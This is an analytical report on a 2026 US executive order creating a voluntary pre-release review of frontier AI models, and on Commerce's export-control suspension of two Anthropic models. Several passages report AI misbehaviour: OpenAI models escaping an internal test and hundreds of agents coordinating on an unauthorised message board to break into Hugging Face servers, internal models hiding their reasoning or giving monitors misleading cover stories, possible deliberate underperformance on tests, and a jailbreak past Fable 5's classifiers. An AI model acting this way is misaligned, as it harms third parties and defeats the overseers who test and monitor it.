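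Constantin reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. On 4 August officials briefed a larger group in Washington. Forlini's sources said the attendees included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies. The officials told the firms that the framework would stay private but promised a public event later that month to promote it, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026).

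The government has not published a list of participants. The table lists the best-known companies' reported contacts and the separate testing agreements some of them have with CAISI.

| Company | Reported contact with the framework | CAISI testing agreement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reviewed a draft; attended the August briefing | Yes |
| Anthropic | Reviewed a draft; attended the August briefing | Yes |
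| Google | Reviewed a draft | Yes, through Google DeepMind |
| Microsoft | Attended the August briefing | Yes |
| Meta | Attended the August briefing | Not as of late June 2026 |
| Nvidia | Attended the August briefing | None known |
| xAI | None known | Yes |

None of these contacts proves that a company has joined. Some developers had given the government early access to models before the framework existed. Google said on 21 July that it had done so with 3.5 Flash Cyber, and OpenAI worked with officials before it released GPT-5.6 that month.

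*Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that smaller companies and those that publish their models' weights have mostly been left out of the talks. The framework may not apply to companies that publish weights. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) describes it as covering models whose code the developer keeps private, although the order makes no exception for other models. Semafor reported concern in the industry that firms the White House has not briefed may not take part because they do not know what they would be agreeing to.

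### Requests from Congress and outside groups

Five Democratic senators wrote to six senior officials on the day the White House confirmed that the framework was final (U.S. Senate, 2026). Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly made nine requests and asked for a reply within 30 days. They wanted to know what standards and legal powers the administration would use to restrict a model, which agencies would decide, and how a company could contest the decision. They also asked whether independent experts could take part in the benchmarking, and what legal basis officials had for telling a company to modify a model. They said that a predictable review process needs a statute, and warned that customers who cannot rely on American models may turn to Chinese ones.

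Two days later, Republican Senator Jim Banks wrote to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about unreleased AI models. *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models* (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, 2026) connects his letter to recent security incidents. In one, OpenAI models escaped from an internal test in July and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The notice period does little about this danger because its timing depends on when a developer plans to share a model with partners, and a model can cause harm inside the company long before then.

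On 9 September, 28 organisations sent Trump a letter asking him to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the letter, and its signatories ranged from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen. They accepted that the government might have to withhold some portions for security or confidentiality, but asked for the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They argued that secrecy favours the largest developers, and that Congress needs to see the framework while it considers its own rules. The administration could meet most of this request by explaining how a review starts and ends, without revealing its hacking tests.

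### What has come out since

On 7 August, Protect Democracy filed requests for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records, subject to exemptions. It sued on 1 September. Two weeks later the White House science office released 132 pages, almost entirely blacked out. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) found little in them except that Michael Kratsios, the science adviser, and Ethan Klein, the US Chief Technology Officer, had taken part in the correspondence.

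On 30 September Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Two weeks after the accord, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still unpublished and that outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Such a restriction would matter to Britain's AI Security Institute, which tested Mythos Preview.

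The government then refused to release any part of the framework. On 30 October it told Protect Democracy that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. According to Bot Mutiny, the index that came with the refusal lists the framework's title, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", its date, 31 July, and its length, seven pages.

The index also lists 28 records, nearly all emails, telling AI developers which trusted partners the government had cleared for early access to a covered model. The government says the names come from confidential customer lists that the National Cyber Director's office had received. This suggests that developers propose their own customers and the government approves them. The earliest of the 28 dates from 25 June, five weeks before the framework was finished, so officials were clearing partners before they had final written rules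 for doing so.

The government is withholding the framework partly under an exemption for properly classified information, although officials described the framework as unclassified in August. The two positions are compatible because officials may classify a document after someone requests it if they meet stricter conditions. A judge could examine whether they met them. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions by 6 November, and no version of the framework appears to have been published since.

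## Why can the notice period not stop a release?

Executive Order 14409 gives officials a chance to examine a frontier model before its developer shares it, but no legal power to stop its release. Even if the NSA tests a covered frontier model and concludes that releasing it would be dangerous, the developer can still release it. The order imposes no duty on developers and relies on no statute that could impose one.

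### A request without a statute

The order opens by invoking the President's authority under "the Constitution and the laws of the United States of America", a formula presidents use routinely. When they want to bind private companies, they usually name a statute as well, as Trump did with the Defense Production Act in his 2020 order on meat plants. The AI order cites specific statutes in only two places: once to define a national security system, and once to list the criminal laws on identity fraud, hacking and wire fraud that the Attorney General is to enforce against people who use AI to break into computers. None of these statutes lets an official hold back a model's release.

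The government has not publicly named a statute since then. In its lawsuit, Protect Democracy sought records identifying the legal authority for the framework. Bot Mutiny reports that the government identified one record, the draft order of 24 May, and withheld it. A President needs no statute to have his own officials test a model that a company has offered them, though he would need one to punish a company that does not offer a model. Protect Democracy therefore goes too far when it argues on its website that officials set up the process without "legal authority of any kind".

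Under section 3(c), section 3 gives officials no power to make developers obtain a licence, permit or advance clearance before they build, publish or distribute a new model, so it does not oblige a developer to wait for approval. Because the clause mentions publication, it covers developers that give away their models' weights as well as those that sell remote access.

The clause is much narrower than a ban on licensing because it controls only how officials may read section 3. Congress can still pass a licensing law, and agencies can still use their existing statutory powers. Trump could also remove the clause with another order.

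Kevin Hassett had suggested medicines as a model, but the order gives the government much less power over AI models than the Food and Drug Administration has over drugs. A drug company must apply to the FDA and show that a new drug is safe and effective, and it breaks the law if it sells the drug without approval. Under the order, an AI developer has no duty to tell anyone about a new model. The classified benchmark determines which models are covered, but even a covered model does not have to meet any standard before release. An objection from the NSA has no legal effect, so a company can ignore it without penalty. *Oversight by Invitation* (Loring, Lee and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the law firm Jones Walker, concludes that the scheme resembles oversight but includes no power to refuse a release.

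A developer that thinks the NSA has wrongly designated its model can ignore the designation, because it brings no obligation. The question of which models are covered therefore matters less than it seems. Vivek Chilukuri, in the Center for a New American Security's line-by-line comments on the order (2026), points out that the text does not settle what happens if the company and the government disagree about a designation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the NSA's dual role in setting the threshold and judging which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch its mistakes. Both are fair complaints about the quality of the decision.

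When the 30 days run out, the developer decides whether to release. It can also decide sooner, because the order provides for "up to" 30 days of access and does not require a developer to let the testers finish.

### The powers that section 5 leaves in place

Section 5 of Executive Order 14409 contains the general provisions that end most modern executive orders. Under section 5(a), nothing in the order affects the authority that the law already grants to a department or agency. The Commerce Department therefore kept its power over exports and the Pentagon kept its power to choose suppliers, but the clause adds nothing to these powers. An agency that wants to stop a release must meet the conditions of the statute it invokes, as it had to before Trump signed the order.

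Sections 3(c) and 5(a) of the order together explain how the Commerce Department could act against Anthropic ten days after the President had disclaimed any licensing requirement. The department relied on export control law, and section 3(c) limits only section 3. The Center for American Progress is therefore wrong, on the text, to call the administration's conduct "a stark contradiction" of the order. The criticism is stronger as a complaint about policy, because a developer that read the disclaimer on 2 June would not have expected the government to force a model off the market on 12 June.

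Developers cannot enforce the disclaimer in court either, because under section 5(c) the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the United States. A company could not use the order to make officials finish within 30 days or protect its secrets as promised. It could still sue under another law, such as the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside many kinds of unlawful agency action. An executive order cannot take away the right to sue under such a law.

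### A release planned for 1 March

Suppose a developer plans to release a covered model to its trusted partners on 1 March 2027. The longest possible notice period would start on 30 January, which counts as day 1, and end on 28 February.

A developer that never contacts the government can release a model to its partners without violating the order, and the NSA may learn about the release from the news. Officials who hear about the model in advance can ask for access, but the company can refuse. The White House made such a request for Meta's models in June 2026, when Hale reported on the pressure to join the review. After the release, an agency that becomes a customer can test the model within the terms of service. The NSA, CISA and the Treasury cannot use the order to suspend the model. The Commerce Department could step in if export law covered it, but would have to build its case without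 having examined the model. Staying silent therefore protects a developer in practice as well as in law, because officials who know little about a model will find it harder to show that a statute's conditions are met.

Now suppose the developer does open access on 30 January. On 23 February, day 25, the NSA reports that the model can break into well-defended networks and asks the developer to wait. The developer disagrees and releases the model on schedule, which is also lawful. Other agencies have five days between the objection and the release to use their own powers. Commerce could require a licence to export the model if the legal conditions were met. The Pentagon could refuse to buy it, and CISA could direct civilian agencies to keep it off their systems, but neither step would prevent sales to anyone else.

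It is unclear whether the NSA could give its test results to Commerce. The order calls for limits on how the government uses and discloses what it learns. The framework was expected to contain the detailed rules, but the White House planned to share it only with participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Strict rules might prevent officials from using voluntary test results as evidence for a restriction, but developers would be more reluctant to volunteer if the rules were loose. A participating company might also have signed a promise to delay its release if the NSA objected, and the government could try to enforce that promise as a contract. The order does not call for such a promise, and outsiders cannot check whether the framework does.

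In the worst case for the government, the developer opens access on 30 January and then publishes the weights on 8 February, day 10. The order does not forbid this. People around the world could download copies within hours, and the developer could not get them back. Officials could ask websites to remove the files, prosecutors could charge people who used the model for hacking, and CISA could tell civilian agencies to fix vulnerable software quickly. These steps would limit the damage but not undo the release. To prevent the release, an agency would have had to act before 8 February, under a statute that covered publication. It would probably have faced a First Amendment challenge, since American courts are deeply suspicious of orders that stop someone from publishing.

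The review may never have covered such a developer. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported in August that the framework would leave out open models. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) described the exemption as covering those made by American companies. Xinhua, China's state news agency, gave more detail in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), drawing partly on the *Wall Street Journal*. It reported that officials wanted developers to submit only closed American models with "state-of-the-art" hacking abilities, a phrase that companies and the White House might interpret differently. It added that officials might review open-weight models later if their capabilities jumped.

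There is a reasonable argument for concentrating on the strongest models, which may well be closed. But it is hard to justify exempting open models because of how they are released. A missed danger does more harm in an open model, because the developer can't withdraw it as they could a closed one.

### Dangers outside the benchmark

The benchmark focuses on hacking, so it leaves out other risks besides the biological ones that James Sanders, another researcher at the Center for a New American Security, mentions. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, as summarised by the Center for American Progress, groups the risks of frontier models into misuse, malfunction and effects on society as a whole. Malfunction includes a loss of human control over a system. A hacking test can show that a model would be dangerous if it escaped control, but not how likely it is to escape.

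Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues that tests work best in cybersecurity because the results are relatively objective, since a model either exploits an existing software flaw or does not. Judging whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon is more difficult because nobody can run the experiment to the end. A threshold based on hacking is therefore a practical place to start and easier to defend than a broader one, but falling below it does not show that a model is safe.

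Even for hacking, the government has to decide whether to let the threshold rise. Sanders explains that a fixed threshold will cover more and more models as other developers catch up, while a rising one will cover only the most advanced. A rising threshold keeps the workload manageable, but a model that would have alarmed officials in 2026 might later reach the public without review, even though it would be just as able to break into an unpatched hospital network.

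### The models that companies keep for themselves

A model that stays inside the company never triggers the notice period, and this gap has grown more serious as internal models have moved further ahead of public ones. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November, drew on more than two dozen sources. The sources said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than any they had released, and that these models had been difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests.

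Mills's sources are anonymous, but public events support much of what they said. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproven for more than 150 years. The models that broke into Hugging Face's servers in July were also unreleased.

The employees Mills describes were debating whether to stop releasing future frontier models and use them only inside the companies. Some thought the control problems could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models. If a company used its strongest models only internally, the notice period would not apply to them. The company might then sell narrower products based on those models, and it is unclear from the order whether that would count as releasing them. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility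 begins in training. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.

Sanders warned in June that the order could lead companies to use their models more internally, because only external release prompts a review. The effect is probably small, because a voluntary 30-day delay is minor compared with the revenue from a frontier model, and Mills's sources were worried about safety, not the NSA's timetable.

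Other arrangements cover some of what the notice period leaves out. The September accord that Mascellino reported covers companies' internal controls, though it too is voluntary. California has gone further with a law, SB 53, which Loring and colleagues consider the most developed of the state regimes. It requires large frontier developers to send the state's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. California therefore has a legal right to information about internal models that the NSA does not have under the notice period.

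### Is 30 days long enough?

There is little public evidence on how long government evaluations take, but one case from 2026 gives a rough idea. On 26 June OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress cites this sequence as evidence of informal licensing, but it also shows that officials could reach a decision within 12 days of the start of a preview. They had seen the model's capabilities before the preview, so the whole review took longer. The dates do not show how thorough it was.

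Outside testers have often had less than 30 days. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers only days to examine its latest models, compared with six months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months of testing. The same month, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, cautioned that it had tested OpenAI's o3 for a relatively short time and with simple supporting software, and that the model would probably have performed better if METR had put in more effort. A month would have given testers more time, but not enough to find the capabilities that were discovered after two months with GPT-4.

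More recent work points to problems that extra time might not solve. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview on a network with no defenders, so even a longer test would not have shown how the model would fare against a well-defended one.

The Hugging Face attack shows how much work it can take to understand what large numbers of AI agents do together. METR and Redwood Research, another independent group, reconstructed it from about 1,300 transcripts. According to Protect Democracy, they found that roughly 1,200 agents had coordinated on an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their analysis and OpenAI's 37-page report appeared about six weeks after the incident, which is longer than the notice period, even though the investigators already knew that something had gone wrong. The comparison is loose because an investigation is a different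 task from a pre-release test. But a tester who examined one copy of a model at a time could easily miss behaviour that appears only when hundreds of copies work together.

Models may also behave differently because they are being tested. Researchers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch dangerous plans. According to Mills, some of the most advanced internal models have hidden their reasoning or produced a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. If that is right, finding nothing dangerous after 30 days is weaker evidence of safety than it would have been with earlier models. The problem is smaller when testing for a specific skill than when testing for intentions, although a model could also deliberately underperform on a hacking exercise.

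The Congressional Research Service lists a review period too short to identify risks as one of the scheme's potential gaps. Loring and colleagues are harsher. They argue that the administration could so easily cut the window from 90 days to 30 because it saw the review as a burden on competitiveness and not as a safeguard. They may be right about the politics, but how many days the tests need is a separate question. Computers can run many hacking exercises in parallel, so a month may be plenty to determine whether a model crosses a known threshold, but it is much less likely to be enough to discover a danger that no one thought to test for.

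Proposals to improve the quality of the review could increase the time pressure. The Federation of American Scientists wants independent research centres that work under contract to the government, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the evaluation standards. It accepts that an extra assessor would add time and expense, but thinks both would be manageable because these centres already have secure facilities and trained staff.

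### What a voluntary review can accomplish

A review can be useful without the power to block a release. If a model can find serious flaws in widely used software, early access matters more than a veto because it lets defenders use the model before attackers do. The government and the trusted partners can find flaws, software makers can write fixes, and network operators can install them before the public release. A hacker with the same model cannot then exploit the repaired flaws on updated systems.

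Anthropic was already distributing Mythos Preview in this way. On the day Trump signed the order, the company added roughly 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to its programme for defenders, according to Loring and colleagues. In July the White House launched GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software flaws that the order had called for, and said it had begun to collect and prioritise flaws from across industries.

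This work also has limits. Chilukuri doubts that rural hospitals and local utilities can keep up, because many have barely adopted the security practices of a decade ago. A software company can issue a fix within days, but some machines may still be unpatched years later. GOLD EAGLE also appears to depend on a 2015 law that shields companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats. When Protect Democracy sued on 1 September, that protection was due to expire at the end of the month, and Congress had not agreed on an extension. A senior official had said that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without the protection.

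Voluntary terms also make it easier for companies to cooperate. A developer that knows the NSA cannot use the order to block its product has less reason to hide an alarming test result or delay contact until the last moment. Anthropic called the order "an important step" within hours and promised to help carry it out. The government can see models that it has no general power to inspect, without first having to get a law through Congress. In return, the companies work more closely with defence and civilian agencies on security. However, the Congressional Research Service warns that they may face more probing questions about their models, and that the sensitive details collected in federal systems could attract hackers.

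The notice period need not delay a release by a full 30 days. A developer can give the government access while its own staff finish safety tests and prepare the launch. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the period. A company that plans ahead might lose no time, but one that finishes a model under pressure from a rival would have to either wait or skip the review.

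Loring and colleagues object that the developers most likely to volunteer already test their models carefully, so the government's review partly duplicates work they would have done anyway. Companies that compete on speed have less reason to join. The objection is sound, but a second tester can add more than they suggest, especially if it can compare models from rival developers. Just Security makes the more serious point that a voluntary system cannot bind a reckless developer, or one that cooperates today and changes its mind later.

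Chilukuri thinks the arrangement "can certainly work" but questions how long it will. It works best while a few closed developers hold the most dangerous capabilities and want good relations with Washington. As more companies reach the same level, it becomes more likely that at least one will decline to take part, and its model could give attackers the capabilities that the others had delayed releasing.

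## Can export control law take a model off the market?

In June 2026, export control law took two new Anthropic models off the market for 18 days. The Commerce Department told the company that it needed a licence to let foreigners use them, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. The department's legal power to require this licence is much less certain. Export law applies when something leaves the country or when someone passes technology to a foreigner, but Anthropic's customers never received the models themselves.

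### Three days on sale

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share an underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations for defensive security work. Fable 5 was for the general public, so Anthropic added classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen for dangerous requests. When a classifier blocked a request about hacking, an older model, Opus 4.8, answered instead. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

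Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak that got past Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, but also develops its own AI models. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The order to Anthropic came at the end of what *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) calls a 24-hour scramble.

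On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before it exported either model. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the requirement as covering export "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". This included foreign nationals on Anthropic's staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. He gave no specific details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

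Lutnick's order did not forbid Anthropic to serve Americans, but it took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut everyone off within hours. Guessing was dangerous because a wilful violation of export law can bring a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison, and civil penalties do not require intent to break the law. Even a nationality check that was 99% accurate would have let through a huge number of foreigners, because Anthropic counted its users in the hundreds of millions.

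### How serious was the flaw?

The government published no technical evidence when it acted. Its account came mainly from David Sacks, the former White House adviser, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports what he said. (Alan Rozenshtein was a law professor when he wrote it and later joined Anthropic.) Sacks claimed that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had demonstrated the jailbreak, and that Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He said the result enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", and accused the company of putting a consumer product ahead of safety.

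Anthropic described a far more ordinary technique, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Fable 5 identified several vulnerabilities this way, and in one case wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could reproduce the exploit, including its own small and cheap Haiku 4.5.

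More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter in support of Anthropic. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that a security researcher who had seen the underlying work said it was defensive research and not a jailbreak.

Anthropic's account is easier to check because Anthropic named the models that could do the same work. But the two sides were partly arguing about different things. Hoefer distinguishes between controlling a model because it adds to what an adversary can already do and controlling it because it has a sensitive capability, whatever else is available. Anthropic's comparison with other models is a strong answer to the first concern, but a weaker one to an official who worries that someone has just got past the safeguards on an exceptionally good hacking model. Hoefer points out that a government cannot take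 back a capability once it has spread, so waiting for proof could mean acting too late.

Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow. No tester had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities, and the company doubted that anyone could make a model completely resistant to narrow ones. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough reason to withdraw a model, no frontier developer could release anything.

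The government's later explanations did not settle the matter. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, S&P Global (2026) reported. When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, Commerce's testing unit. But Anthropic said CAISI's researchers had tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Hoefer also mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had got access to Mythos. Anthropic said the government never raised this concern with the company.

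### How the models came back

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday 15 June, and its co-founder Tom Brown later met Lutnick. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter lifting the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but only for organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. He kept the right to change the list "at any time" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). About 200 firms had been using Mythos earlier in June (Wingrove and Metz, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, 2026).

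Fable 5 stayed under the original restriction. For the next four days, Anthropic's foreign engineers could not legally work with it, even though it had more safeguards than the version they were allowed to work with.

Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. According to Bove (2026), Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. The legal controls had lasted 18 days, from 12 June. Anthropic's announcement shows that it restored public access on 1 July, not 30 June as Rasser states, so Fable 5's users waited 19 days. Accounts of the episode differ by a day because some count to the end of the controls and others to the return of the service.

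To get the models back on the market, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts harmless coding work more often. The company promised the government more early access to future models and computing power for testing. Commerce accepted a fix aimed at one technique, which suggests officials did not believe the safeguards had failed generally.

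### The two provisions in Lutnick's letter

The Export Control Reform Act, which Congress passed in August 2018, is the permanent legal basis for the Export Administration Regulations (Akin Gump, *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls*, 2018). These regulations cover "dual-use" items, meaning goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security usually controls an item by publishing a rule, and exporters then check whether they need a licence to send their product to its destination.

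An is-informed letter is much quicker. The bureau writes privately to one company to say it now needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China, often before issuing a public rule. For example, Nvidia received one in August 2022 about its most advanced AI chips, and a general rule followed that October. Anthropic's letter applied to foreigners everywhere, whereas those earlier letters concerned physical products going to particular countries or customers.

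Lutnick relied on one provision in the act and one in the regulations. The statutory provision, section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the U.S. Code, requires the Secretary to control exports of emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. He may use interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export", which clearly permits is-informed letters. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the power before.

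The provision, however, covers only technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", which sets out the identification process. Several departments take part, including Defense, Energy and State. They must consider how far foreign countries have developed the technology, how a control would affect its development in the United States, and whether the control would work. The process must also include a period for public comment. Commerce has not shown that it put Fable 5 and Mythos 5, or models like them, through this process. In 2018 it asked for comments on a list of possible emerging technologies that included AI, but such a broad request is a weak basis for restricting two particular products eight years later.

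On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick about this gap. Their *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) cites the wrong paragraph of section 4817 for the public notice requirement, but the requirement does exist. A month later Kessler gave only a partial answer, testifying that is-informed letters do not necessarily go through the interagency review that licence applications do. That may be correct about sending a letter, but the statute requires agencies to identify the technology before the Secretary uses this power.

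The second provision, the Bureau of Industry and Security's regulation *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)*, lets the bureau require a licence for "specific exports" if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to military intelligence in certain countries. These include China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, Venezuela, Iran and North Korea. The bureau can do this without first going through a public identification process.

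This provision fits the government's stated worry better. Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that he did not explain which "military-intelligence end uses" the models would enable. The regulation defines that term narrowly, mostly as work on military equipment that supports a military intelligence agency. But the regulation also covers exports that might end up with the agency itself, such as Russia's GRU, and the purpose of those exports matters less. It would cover a GRU officer who bought access to Fable 5 through a front company.

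The harder problem for Commerce is the breadth of the order. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the bureau a factual basis for its fear. But it finds no precedent for using this regulation to restrict every foreign person regardless of country or purpose. Commerce could reply that restricting only certain countries would not keep spies out, because a spy can sign up from anywhere. On that reasoning, the words "specific exports" would barely limit the regulation for any product that people can buy online.

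Nor was a licence a realistic way out for Anthropic. The regulation tells officials to review applications with a presumption of denial.

### When a conversation in California counts as an export

The order covered foreigners inside the United States because of a long-standing rule on deemed exports. If an American company gives controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in California, the law treats this as an export to that person's country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* sets out the rule, and the 2018 act defines exports similarly.

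"Foreign person" here excludes US citizens, permanent residents and "protected individuals" (a group that includes many refugees), even if they were born abroad, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports*. A French engineer at Anthropic on a temporary work visa would therefore count as foreign, but a Chinese-born colleague with a green card would not.

The rule makes sense for blueprints, because a foreign engineer who studies jet engine plans in the United States can go home with what she has learned even if she leaves the plans behind. It is less clear what knowledge a foreign customer gains by chatting with an AI model.

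### Is remote access an export?

Suppose a lawyer in Toronto asks Fable 5 to summarise a contract. The model runs on a server in the United States, which sends her the summary. The regulations define an export as an "actual shipment or transmission" of an item out of the country, or as the release of technology or source code to a foreigner inside it. In this case, the summary leaves the country while the model stays on the US server. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) draws the same distinction between possessing a technology and having access to what it can do.

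For years Commerce took the view that such access was not an export. In 2009 it advised that selling computing power over the internet is a service outside the regulations. It applied similar reasoning in 2011 to foreign staff who maintain cloud systems, and in 2014 to software that customers use online without downloading it. According to Mayer Brown, companies have relied widely on these three advisory opinions, which were still on the bureau's website in June 2026. The opinions do not bind a court, and an agency can change its position. But it is awkward for Commerce to threaten criminal penalties for conduct that it has publicly advised is outside its rules.

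A 2016 rule also weakens the deemed export argument. The bureau explained at the time that a "release" must reveal the technology. Briefly seeing an item is not necessarily enough, and neither is "theoretical or potential access" to what is inside it. A Fable 5 user does not see the model's weights, its source code or a description of how it works. Harvard Law Review concludes that calling this a release is "a considerable stretch".

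The essay also draws on the rules for ordinary software. Programmers write readable source code, which a computer translates into object code it can run. A skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from object code to the source, but the deemed export rule still excludes object code, so a company can give a finished program to a foreigner in Chicago without triggering the rule. If giving someone the whole program is not a release, it is hard to see why answering their questions with a program that stays on the company's server should be. This comparison applies only to foreigners inside the United States. Sending object code abroad is still an export, because the program itself leaves the country.

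Anthropic's customers might also have relied on section 734.7 of the regulations, which generally exempts published software, meaning software that anyone can obtain. Harvard Law Review considers this a plausible argument for Anthropic. The exception seems a poor fit, though, because the public could use Fable 5 but could not get a copy of it, and Mythos 5 was not open to the public. It fits a model with freely downloadable weights much better.

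Another exemption, for "informational materials" such as books and films, may be more useful. Emergency powers law protects these materials from government controls, and Congress wrote the same limit into section 4817, which bars the Secretary from using the emerging technology power against anything that the emergency law exempts. Harvard Law Review nonetheless treats the exemption as a limit that export regulations lack. A court would have to decide whether an AI model or its answers qualify, and the exemption does not cover some items under older export controls.

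Congress has been considering whether to give Commerce the power that Lutnick assumed it had when he wrote his letter. The Remote Access Security Act would amend the 2018 act to let the bureau regulate foreigners' remote use of controlled items. Its supporters were thinking mainly of Chinese companies that rent advanced American chips over the internet. The House passed the bill in January 2026, and it was still pending at the end of June. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both read the bill as a sign that the bureau lacks the power today. Their reading is reasonable, but the bill isn't conclusive evidence for it, because Congress sometimes passes laws to remove doubt about a power an agency already has.

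### The best case for Commerce

The government's critics have mostly overlooked one argument in its favor, based on how the 2018 act defines "export". Congress wrote that the term *includes* sending an item abroad and releasing technology to a foreigner in the United States, so it could also cover other activities. The Commerce Department's own regulations are narrower, because in them an export "means" the activities on a list. Commerce could therefore try to add remote access to the list by issuing a new rule. It did not do so before writing to Anthropic, and an agency has to follow its regulations until it changes them.

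*Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) makes the broader argument for the government that export controls have always covered intangible technology as well as physical goods, and that a frontier model is just the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. This is persuasive about the law's purpose, but a court would still want to know which words in the law cover a customer's prompt.

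Commerce could argue that those words cover remote access, because a rival can use it to distill a model and so gain some of its abilities without a copy of its weights. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other Chinese laboratories of distilling its models.

But distilling a model takes a great many questions, and the lawyer in Toronto has asked only one. The 2016 rule also seems to exclude transfers that are possible but haven't happened, just as the object code rule doesn't count the chance that an engineer will reconstruct the source code. Commerce would have a stronger legal case if it required a licence for bulk use by companies that might train competing models.

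Rozenshtein suggests that some of the model's answers might themselves be controlled technology. The regulations cover information needed to develop or use a controlled item. Since 2022 they have applied to certain technology for developing "intrusion software", which defeats a computer's defences, so a detailed answer about how to build such software might qualify. The answer would clearly be released, because the user receives it.

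This argument could justify controlling particular kinds of output, but Lutnick restricted the models themselves and did not name any controlled item that their answers would help to produce. To defend a total ban on this basis, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not block the controlled answers, which was the point in dispute. The rules on intrusion software also make exceptions for people who report vulnerabilities or respond to attacks. If Anthropic described the Amazon test accurately, much of the output might have been permitted.

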